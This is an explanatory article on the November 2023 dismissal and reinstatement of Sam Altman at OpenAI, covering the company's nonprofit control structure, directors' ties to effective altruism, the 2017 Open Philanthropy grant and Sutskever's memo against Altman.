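# The November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis as a Test of Effective Altruist Influence over an AI Company

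## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the five days of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had been reinstated, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The directors did not answer to shareholders, because they sat on the board of a charity that controlled the company. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity. Those ties are a large part of why people who want AI companies to put safety first still argue about the episode.

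### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI (2015) announced its goal as advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. It is unclear whether the full sum ever arrived. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the founders had also considered a government project, but saw no feasible way to start one, and a venture-backed startup. They rejected the startup because they did not want a single for-profit company to hold a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

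The legal form followed from that choice. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, creates a corporation that has no shares and is "not organized for the private gain of any person". The corporation's property is irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purposes.

According to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, OpenAI's researchers noticed around 2019 that language models got better at predicting text as they got larger. A much larger model needed more computing power than a charity could easily pay for out of donations. So in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a commercial company it called "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and everything beyond the limit went to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round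 of investors was 100 times the money they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the new company, and by November 2023 it had pledged as much as $13 billion.

The nonprofit's board kept control of all this. The new company's first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles centered on the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*). Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Two rules were meant to limit conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake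 in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the chain of control as it stood by 2023. The board of OpenAI, Inc., the charity, was at the top. The charity wholly owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the capped-profit business, by then called OpenAI Global, LLC. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors and was the majority owner of the business, while Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The people with money in the business had a claim on its profits, but the charity's directors had the power to choose who ran it. Fortune (2023), which reviewed a chart of the structure from late 2022, reported that the nonprofit had full governance rights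 and that no director could hold any financial interest, a stricter rule than the one in 2019.

The operating agreement of OpenAI Global advised investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play in a world with AGI. A notice on the cover of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a related company whose members included OpenAI staff, said that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. It added that the company might never make a profit and was free to put all its cash flow back into research without owing its members anything.

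This structure lasted until 28 October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its adherents compare causes by how much an extra dollar or career would achieve in each, which draws them to problems that other donors neglect. Many work on global poverty or animal welfare. Others came to think, well before ChatGPT, that advanced AI might be the most neglected problem.

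They reasoned, in Platformer's summary, that progress in AI might speed up and compound, producing a superintelligence before anyone had made the necessary preparations. Even a moderate chance of this would make the stakes enormous, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone was funding work on it. EA groups became early funders of research into AI's long-term consequences. The movement's reputation fell sharply in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the best-known effective altruists, turned out to have defrauded customers of billions of dollars.

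The largest EA-linked funder of AI safety work was Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its main donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI and obtained a seat on the board. Toner had once worked for Open Philanthropy, and McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that incubates EA nonprofits. "EA-linked" here means that a director or seat has a documented tie of this kind to EA organisations, funding or posts. It does not mean that the person acts on the movement's behalf, although a good deal of the commentary in November 2023 assumed that directors with such ties did.

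### Six directors, four votes

In November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra's report of her trial testimony. Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had joined in September 2021.

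At the start of the year there had been nine. John Loeber, who pieced together the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages the day after the dismissal, gives the dates on which the other three left:

- Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture capitalist, left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. The news came out in March.
- Shivon Zilis, also from venture capital, resigned on 23 March without a public explanation.
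- Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, resigned on 13 July to run for president.

OpenAI filled none of the three seats. A reader commenting on Loeber's chronology, citing reporting in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, attributed this to a stalemate among the remaining directors over whom to appoint.

The three departures cut the board from nine to six, which lowered the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner made four. Because four is also a majority of seven, two of the three departed directors would have had to stay to deny them a majority. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one had stayed. That could still be true, since a seventh director might have talked the others out of it or told Altman what was coming.

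Sutskever's vote mattered most, because without it the three independent directors could at best have tied with the three from the company. The two EA-linked directors were half of the majority but only a third of the board, so they could not have removed anyone by themselves.

OpenAI's bylaws allowed the board to act quickly. Under the version that OpenAI filed in California, dated January 2016, the directors are also the corporation's "members", a position roughly like that of shareholders in an ordinary company. The members could remove any director at any time, with or without cause. They could do this without a meeting or prior notice if a majority of the whole membership signed a written consent, which meant four signatures when there were six members.

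Acting as a board took longer than acting as members. A special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, even by telephone or electronic message, and the board needed every director's written consent to decide without a meeting. Only the board, not the members, could dismiss the chief executive, with or without cause. Under the 2016 text, the quickest route for a majority that wanted surprise was therefore to act as members to remove the dissenting directors, then dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent of the remaining directors.

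This text may have been amended before November 2023. The members had the right to change it, and if they were following it, they must have raised its limit of seven directors, because the board later grew to nine. Press accounts in 2023 nonetheless treated the rule on removal as still in force, and the four acted quickly, which is consistent with that rule.

### From 17 to 22 November

At about noon in California on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman, the chairman, was not on the call and had not known about it beforehand. Fortune (2023), in a report on the board's powers, noted that this was odd, since the chair of a board usually decides when it meets. Minutes after the call, the other directors removed Brockman from the board as well.

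In a public statement that OpenAI (2023) posted the same day, the board said it had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities and that it no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no example, then or in the days that followed. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive with immediate effect and announced a search for a permanent one. Brockman would step down as chairman but stay at the company, reporting to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned. An investor told Fortune that the company had not kept its investors informed.

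On Saturday 18 November, the directors stayed silent, and other people at OpenAI began to explain the decision for them. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that it was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Talks about bringing Altman back were already under way.

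On Sunday 19 November, Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Senior managers, including Murati, wanted him reinstated and the board replaced. The directors refused. That night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was completely different, but he did not say what it was.

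Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised almost immediately to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research unit and to take any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report, dates the commitment to Sunday, while O'Brien's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) dates the hiring to Monday.

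On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced. The signatories complained mainly about how the directors had removed Altman and Brockman. They wrote that this process had jeopardised the company's work and that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". According to a later passage, quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, managers had suggested that the directors resign in favour of a qualified board and had worked "around the clock" for an agreement, but the board then replaced Murati. The signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft unit unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. That wording did not commit anyone to leaving, but they added that they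 would act imminently.

More than 500 of the company's employees had signed when the letter first circulated. By the end of the day, 747 out of 770 had signed, or 97 per cent, The Irish Times reported. Sutskever was one of them. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X that morning, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. He kept his seat on the board for the moment, while publicly calling for the board to resign.

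His change of mind was not enough to reverse the board's decision, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still three of the four directors who remained after Altman and Brockman left the board. The three held out through Monday and, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations, were prepared to find out whether the employees really would quit.

Investors, competitors and customers added to the pressure on the board. Venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI were looking for legal ways to force the directors to act, and a group of investors led by Thrive Capital was working to bring Altman back. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to resign. Competitors were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match their salaries. Some of OpenAI's customers began contacting rival AI companies,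 including Anthropic and Cohere. Nadella said in interviews that he would support Altman whether he returned to OpenAI or joined Microsoft. Late that evening, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported it at 1.51 on Wednesday morning in New York, when it was still 10.51 on Tuesday night in California. This time difference is why some accounts date the reinstatement to the 21st and others to the 22nd.

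The new board had three members. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce who had also chaired Twitter's board, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an inquiry into what had happened. Nadella called the new board a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Shear, who had been in charge for about 72 hours, wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

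The changes were made official a week later. On 29 November Altman and Taylor told the staff that Altman was chief executive again, that Murati was returning to her old post, and that Microsoft, which had held no board seat before the crisis, would have a non-voting observer. A committee of Taylor and Summers would oversee the inquiry, and on 8 December Taylor announced that the law firm WilmerHale would conduct it. Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

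### What the episode is used to decide

Less than two months before the dismissal, a Platformer journalist asked Toner on a conference stage whether she would really stop OpenAI's work if circumstances called for it, since the board had that power. She demurred. People have since looked to the five days in November to answer the broader question of whether safety-minded directors could constrain the company they legally controlled.

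The board's attempt to check OpenAI's leadership may have backfired. On Monday, November 20, with the outcome still open, Understanding AI predicted that Altman would be more powerful than before whether he stayed at Microsoft or returned to OpenAI. If that was right, the company's leadership faced fewer checks after the board acted than it had before.

Both answers bear on influence through governance, a strategy that some funders and researchers worried about AI have adopted. They try to shape an AI company's conduct by holding seats, votes or legal powers inside it. Open Philanthropy was pursuing this strategy when it took the board seat in 2017. The most practically important question is what the failure of November 2023 implies for anyone who would try it again, and that question is also the hardest to settle from a single case.

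## How people with ties to effective altruism came to sit on the board

During the crisis Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, wrote an essay blaming the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication". The essay is quoted in *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, Kanebridge News' reprint of Toner's interview with The Wall Street Journal. Khosla wrote as if the directors were a bloc with a creed. Toner told the Journal that they had meant to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission, as Fortune (2023) also reported that December. Anyone on the board could have had that aim. The directors' motives are hard to establish, but how they got their seats and which organisations they were connected with are easier to find out, and those facts only partly fit Khosla's account.

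### Three things that people call EA influence

EA-linked influence means the effect that EA-linked directors or seats had on OpenAI's decisions. A director with ties to EA counts as having influence only if they helped bring about a decision, but nobody at an EA organisation needs to have given them instructions.

Much of the argument in November 2023 merged three different situations:

- **A funder's seat.** An EA funder obtains a place on the board and puts its own person there. At OpenAI the only clear case is the seat that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, took in 2017.
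- **A director with personal ties.** Someone has worked for an EA organisation or helps to govern one, but holds the OpenAI seat in their own right and owes nobody a vote.
- **A director who worries about AI risk.** This person may have no connection with the movement at all.

Worry about AI does not work as a test of EA influence at OpenAI, because Altman, whom the board dismissed, shared it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Murati and Altman signed it, but Brockman did not.

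What people call themselves is also weak evidence of their ties to EA. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that many people in the tech industry dropped the EA label after the collapse of FTX, while the movement's social networks, values and vocabulary survived. A director who didn't mention EA in 2023 might have had no connection with it or might have been cautious about disclosing one. Jobs, board memberships and grants are more reliable evidence.

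### The grant of March 2017

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership that began in 2011 between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had founded, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Three months before it became an independent organisation, it announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The money was for general support, so OpenAI could decide how to spend it. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

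Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to play a part in how OpenAI approached safety and governance. It thought general financial support would probably do some good as well.

Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI because it wanted to become closely involved with one of the few organisations in industry that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought such organisations could host technical safety research and make it respectable, and would help to shape policy discussions if transformative AI looked close. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted this description best, with a smaller company called Vicarious as a possible third.

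When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely as a way to reduce risk. Open Philanthropy thought this might turn out to be right, but that the opposite might too, for instance if it became important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI. It said OpenAI's leaders appeared to be "highly value-aligned with us", though it would not be surprised by disagreements later.

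The grant was much larger than any other Open Philanthropy had made in this area, and Open Philanthropy defended the size at some length in its announcement. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Since it believed nobody could plan well ten years ahead, it preferred to build a close relationship that would help it react to many possible futures rather than bet on one line of research.

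Karnofsky's job description was modest. He planned to visit about once a week for staff and other meetings. He expected to argue for promising alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), intensive analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that focused on AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees. The plan contains nothing about restraining a chief executive or weighing profit against safety, which is understandable because OpenAI had no commercial arm in 2017. The seat was meant for an adviser and advocate, but six years later people would judge it by how well it restrained the company.

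Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally each year. It would assess whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI groups, and how far OpenAI's leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy on the risks. At the end of the three years, it would conduct a deeper review to consider renewal and assess whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

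There is little public evidence of what Karnofsky achieved on the board. One person who had discussed the matter with him wrote that Karnofsky had kept room on the board for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. According to a second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy employee believed that the seat had led to good changes but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders cannot check either claim. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it then had on research into controlling superhuman AI, and at least one observer saw this as a result of the grant. That seems doubtful, because Karnofsky had left the board nearly two years earlier and Sutskever helped to lead the team that was to get the computing power.

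The announcement ended by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy had based its view of which laboratories mattered "in large part" on what its technical advisers thought, so its choice of OpenAI as a grantee was hard to separate from these relationships from the start. It also had other advisers and consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding, and events suggest that it was right about OpenAI's importance.

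### What became of the seat

The grant's three years ended in 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board until the autumn of 2021. According to Loeber, he resigned over a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, with her brother. The same family connection had linked Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017.

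Toner joined the board on 8 September 2021. In October or November, OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from the list of directors on its website and added hers. Its tax filing for 2021 names both because each was a director at some point that year, so it doesn't show whether they ever served together.

Beyond those dates, accounts of the succession rest on inference. Loeber reasoned that Karnofsky had picked Toner to replace him because she had worked at Open Philanthropy and his seat appeared to be permanent. Others in EA circles remembered hearing that she was meant to replace him. *Tasha McCauley*, a wiki page that reproduces a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that the Open Philanthropy seat went to Toner. It would be surprising if Karnofsky had played no part in her selection, but a departing director nominating his successor is different from a funder filling a seat that belongs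 to it.

There is decent evidence that Open Philanthropy no longer controlled the seat by 2021. A reader who commented on Loeber's chronology wrote that the agreement had covered only three years. On that account, Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not forced her onto the board, and she could not pass the seat on to anyone. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows AI companies closely, asked Open Philanthropy, which confirmed that it no longer controlled the seat. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant had brought a seat "for a few years". Loeber's description of Toner's seat as "bought-and-paid-for" is therefore fair for 2017 but probably wrong for 2021.

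By November 2023, no EA funder held a seat on OpenAI's board. If the other directors had agreed to remove Toner that autumn, Open Philanthropy would have had no right to name her successor. Some people who work on AI safety have since argued that letting this right lapse was a worse mistake than making the grant.

Over these years, the number of directors with documented EA ties changed less than the size of the board. The table uses the tax filings and dates that Loeber collected.

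| Date | Directors | Directors with documented EA ties |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | Karnofsky |
| End of 2020 | 8 | Karnofsky, McCauley |
| End of 2021, after Karnofsky's departure | 9 | McCauley, Toner |
| November 2023 | 6 | McCauley, Toner |

By jobs and posts held, the effective altruism movement had two directors on OpenAI's board, and their share of the board rose from two ninths to a third in 2023 because three other directors left. This count includes McCauley throughout, although it is unclear when her EA posts began. Observers who counted directors by their sympathies instead of their ties got much higher numbers. One tally for 2021 put five directors on the "EA" side by adding D'Angelo and Shivon Zilis and by counting both Karnofsky and Toner. By that tally, the movement had nearly controlled OpenAI for years.

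### The label and the four directors

Toner has the clearest ties to effective altruism. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 she was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that had received most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. GovAI now lists her on its board of directors.

OpenAI's lawyers have tried to connect Toner to Anthropic. Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, asks about a series of links: Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, which was associated with Karnofsky, who was married to Daniela Amodei, who was at Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of the first link. The links show that Toner moved in the same small circle as the founders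 of a competitor, which nobody disputes, but not that any of them influenced her vote. The best evidence that she leaned towards Anthropic is Sutskever's recollection that she was the most supportive director when a merger with it came up briefly after Altman's dismissal, but he also recalled that he was the only one against it.

McCauley was one of five trustees of Effective Ventures, alongside William MacAskill, a founder of the movement. She too was on GovAI's advisory board, and she is now a GovAI director. Loeber found no source explaining how she came to join OpenAI's board, and the Astral Codex Ten passage in *Tasha McCauley* also describes this as unknown. Karnofsky already held Open Philanthropy's seat when she joined in 2018, so hers must have been a separate one.

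Loeber objected more to the two directors serving together than to either individually. Of the six people on GovAI's advisory board, two were OpenAI directors, a third worked for Open Philanthropy and a fourth had founded GovAI. He thought it inappropriate for two members of OpenAI's six-person board to be so closely associated with what he called an ideological organisation, and "so strongly and predictably aligned in their voting". He would have asked McCauley to give up her seat to someone truly independent. His complaint is reasonable as a criticism of the board's composition, but it is weaker as an explanation of the dismissal, because two directors without GovAI posts also voted for it.

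Sutskever does not fit the effective altruist label well. He was on the board by the end of 2017 as a founder of OpenAI, and he has no known position at an EA organization. People who had met him disagree about when he began to worry about AI. One remembered him as concerned in about 2017, while another found him in 2018 very excited about building AGI and not much interested in safety.

His testimony further suggests that he was not close to the EA-linked directors. He had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023. When Toner published an article that autumn which, as he remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, he thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he told Altman that he supported removing her. He had also been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year, and said he had been waiting for a board on which the majority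 was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He is unlikely to have been carrying out an EA plan to remove Altman, because a few weeks beforehand he had supported removing one of the two directors whose votes it would have relied on.

D'Angelo is harder to place, but the effective altruist label does not suit him either. His ties to Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, were through business. He had been chief technology officer of Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded, and in 2023 he was a director of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. People who have looked through his public remarks for his opinions on AI risk have formed opposite impressions. By professed belief, he is less of an effective altruist than Larry Summers, who joined the board when Toner and McCauley left. According to the Astral Codex Ten passage, D'Angelo has never explicitly identified with EA or with the movement concerned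 about AI risk, while Summers says that he does "believe in effective altruism".

The effective altruist label could do damage even where it was inaccurate. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders and employees had grown anxious in 2023 about the press portraying them as "a bunch of effective altruists". Two days before Altman's dismissal, they discussed the problem on an internal channel, where one senior executive wrote that the company needed more independence, meaning distance from the movement. Toner's ties to the movement had helped bring her on to the board in 2021, but by November 2023 they had become a reason to want her removed.

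### Did Altman give the board its power?

Branwen argues that OpenAI was so much Altman's creation that the real puzzle is how effective altruists ever gained power over him. He thinks Altman gave them that power. Most people, in his view, instead asked how effective altruists could have let Altman grow strong enough to defeat them.

Altman co-founded OpenAI, was one of its first two directors, and voted for the later ones. He oversaw the design of the capped-profit company, including the rules that kept the nonprofit board in charge of it, took no equity, and said that the board should be able to fire him. He could also have found the $30 million himself. Branwen believes that all this was sincere, and that Altman changed his mind only when OpenAI succeeded beyond anything he had imagined, then quietly tried to take back the control he had given up. This would explain why the directors took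 so long to distrust him, since people who mean to seize control do not usually begin by giving it away. Branwen also concluded from this that the EA-linked directors could have done little, because they had never had any power except what Altman gave them.

Open Philanthropy's account of the grant's origin does not quite fit this. OpenAI had approached it about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger grant and the partnership, so it seems to have asked for its seat. Altman was also not yet chief executive. He was co-chair with Musk, so he could hardly have given the seat away alone.

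Someone replying to a person who had given Altman credit for putting effective altruists on the board offered a different reading, that the two sides had made a trade. In this view, OpenAI got the grant and, more valuably, the approval of a community that might otherwise have denounced it and discouraged talented people from working there. By 2023 OpenAI was rich and famous and needed that approval less, so its leaders had less reason to put up with the directors who came with it. This reading explains the same events without a change of heart, but it assumes Altman had a great deal of foresight, and one critic found it naive to single him out as uniquely scheming. A person involved in the grant remembered his 2017 invitation to Open Philanthropy as relaxed and friendly, with no hard feelings if it declined.

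One reply to Branwen was that Altman could not have known what he was giving away. Sutskever was loyal to Altman when he joined the board, and several directors probably became more worried about AI as the technology improved, so the board of 2023 may have been partly an accident.

Another reader suggested that Altman may once have distrusted his future self and wanted a board that could restrain him. If so, the reader thought, the directors should have found this out early and asked him for stronger powers while he was still willing to grant them.

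The board held its formal authority in its own right. Altman could not take it back as a lender calls in a loan, as Branwen himself emphasised, and the four directors removed him without needing his consent. But they lacked the support of the people who worked for him. At most, the board was lent effective control, the ability to make a decision last against those who oppose it.

### What the $30 million changed

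Critics of the grant suspect that Open Philanthropy helped to build the company it was worried about, a more serious charge than naivety about Altman.

The firmest denial comes from the person involved in the grant, who had reviewed messages from 2016, talked to Karnofsky, and watched many funding rounds as a director of Vicarious. This person gave "effectively 0%" probability to OpenAI not starting up without the grant. They thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised its next round before 2019. They also thought that other early donors might have given more, and that the grant might even have slowed things down a little. Someone on the funder's side has an obvious interest in this answer, but the main point is hard to dispute because OpenAI was more than a year old when the grant was announced.

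The better objection concerns OpenAI's success rather than its existence. One critic argued that frontier research is unpredictable and that money buys more attempts. He compared the research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract huge investment. The chance of at least one success in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With these invented numbers, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26 per cent chance of success. It raises the chance from 63 to 73 per cent for a laboratory that already has $100 million, and barely changes it for one with $500 million. The critic conceded that the grant's effect depends on how much other money OpenAI could draw on.

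The defender replied that investors do not wait for a single spectacular result. At Vicarious, it had been enough for someone to get excited about the story, with smaller milestones along the way. The defender added that OpenAI could also call on its founding donors' pledges. That point is weaker, because the full sum may never have arrived. Musk, one of the main donors, left in February 2018, and by Branwen's account OpenAI was then quickly running out of cash. An assured $10 million a year was therefore worth more in 2018 than it had seemed in 2017. The grant probably helped OpenAI while money was short, but it is unlikely to have decided whether the company survived.

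Both sides may be wrong to focus on the money, which another participant in these debates thought hardly mattered compared with the people. He guessed that staff with EA or similar motives had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years, though he did not think the grant was responsible for most of them being there. Such people did join OpenAI. *Gods and Demons* describes many of its safety staff as early adherents of EA, and online EA and AI safety forums as places that encouraged people to take jobs at the big laboratories to influence them. Karnofsky's seat, and a public statement that OpenAI's leaders shared the funder's values, made OpenAI look like a respectable place to work to such people.

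Karnofsky told Patel that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents, and that it was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He called the question "highly debatable".

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, whom Open Philanthropy had named in its 2017 disclosures, to its board and safety committee. His former advisory post makes him EA-linked by the definition used above, although he does not represent a funder on the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) withheld the kind of approval that came with the 2017 grant. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge the company by behaviour that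 outsiders can verify.

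## What the directors objected to: honesty, oversight or safety

Altman's dismissal is a test of safety governance only if it had something to do with safety. The board's one public explanation was that Altman was "not consistently candid", and it didn't say whether safety was involved. For almost two years, outsiders had to rely mostly on leaks, interviews and a summary of a law firm's findings. Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI later produced sworn evidence. Sutskever testified under oath in a pretrial deposition in October 2025. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland heard from him, Altman, Murati and the former directors Toner, McCauley and Zilis.

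At the trial, Musk's lawyers had good reason to bring out whatever made Altman look dishonest. Musk owns a competing AI company and was asking the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. But the witnesses were under oath, and several had no obvious wish to help Musk.

Directors who care about safety can fall out with a chief executive for several reasons. They may think a particular product is dangerous and want to hold it back. They may accept each product but think the company is moving too fast or caring too much about revenue. Or they may stop believing what the chief executive tells them. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from the people who run it, so if they can't trust the chief executive, they can't oversee safety or much else.

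If the directors tried to stop a dangerous product and failed, OpenAI's structure failed at the job its founders designed it for. The lesson for AI is less direct if they removed the chief executive because he was evasive, since that could have happened at any company.

### Sutskever's memo

The longest written case against Altman is a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever had already made these accusations to the three directors in conversation, after which one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

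Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". When asked in his deposition what he had wanted the directors to do, he answered, "Termination." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Musk's lawyers complained at the deposition that they had never received it.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, then the chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of her questioning going through the memo and asking Sutskever how he knew each thing in it.

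| Charge in the memo | How Sutskever knew, by his own testimony |
|---|---|
| Altman misreported a company lawyer's opinion about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati told him and supplied screenshots. He did not ask the lawyer. |
| Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati told him about a conversation she had had with Brad Lightcap. He did not ask Lightcap. |
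| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei against each other | Murati told him. |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | Murati supplied screenshots. He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between the two. |
| Altman neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired | He did not know the exact terms, though he thought them unfair. |
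| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | This happened to him. |

This is a weak basis for dismissing anyone. The Y Combinator story had passed through at least two people before Sutskever wrote it down, and Paul Graham, who co-founded the incubator, later publicly denied that it had fired Altman. When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

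He did not retract the memo, however. When Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He also described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", and he had written the memo partly in that spirit. At several points in it, he suggested that the directors talk to particular people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether the directors had done so, and he did not remember discussing it with them.

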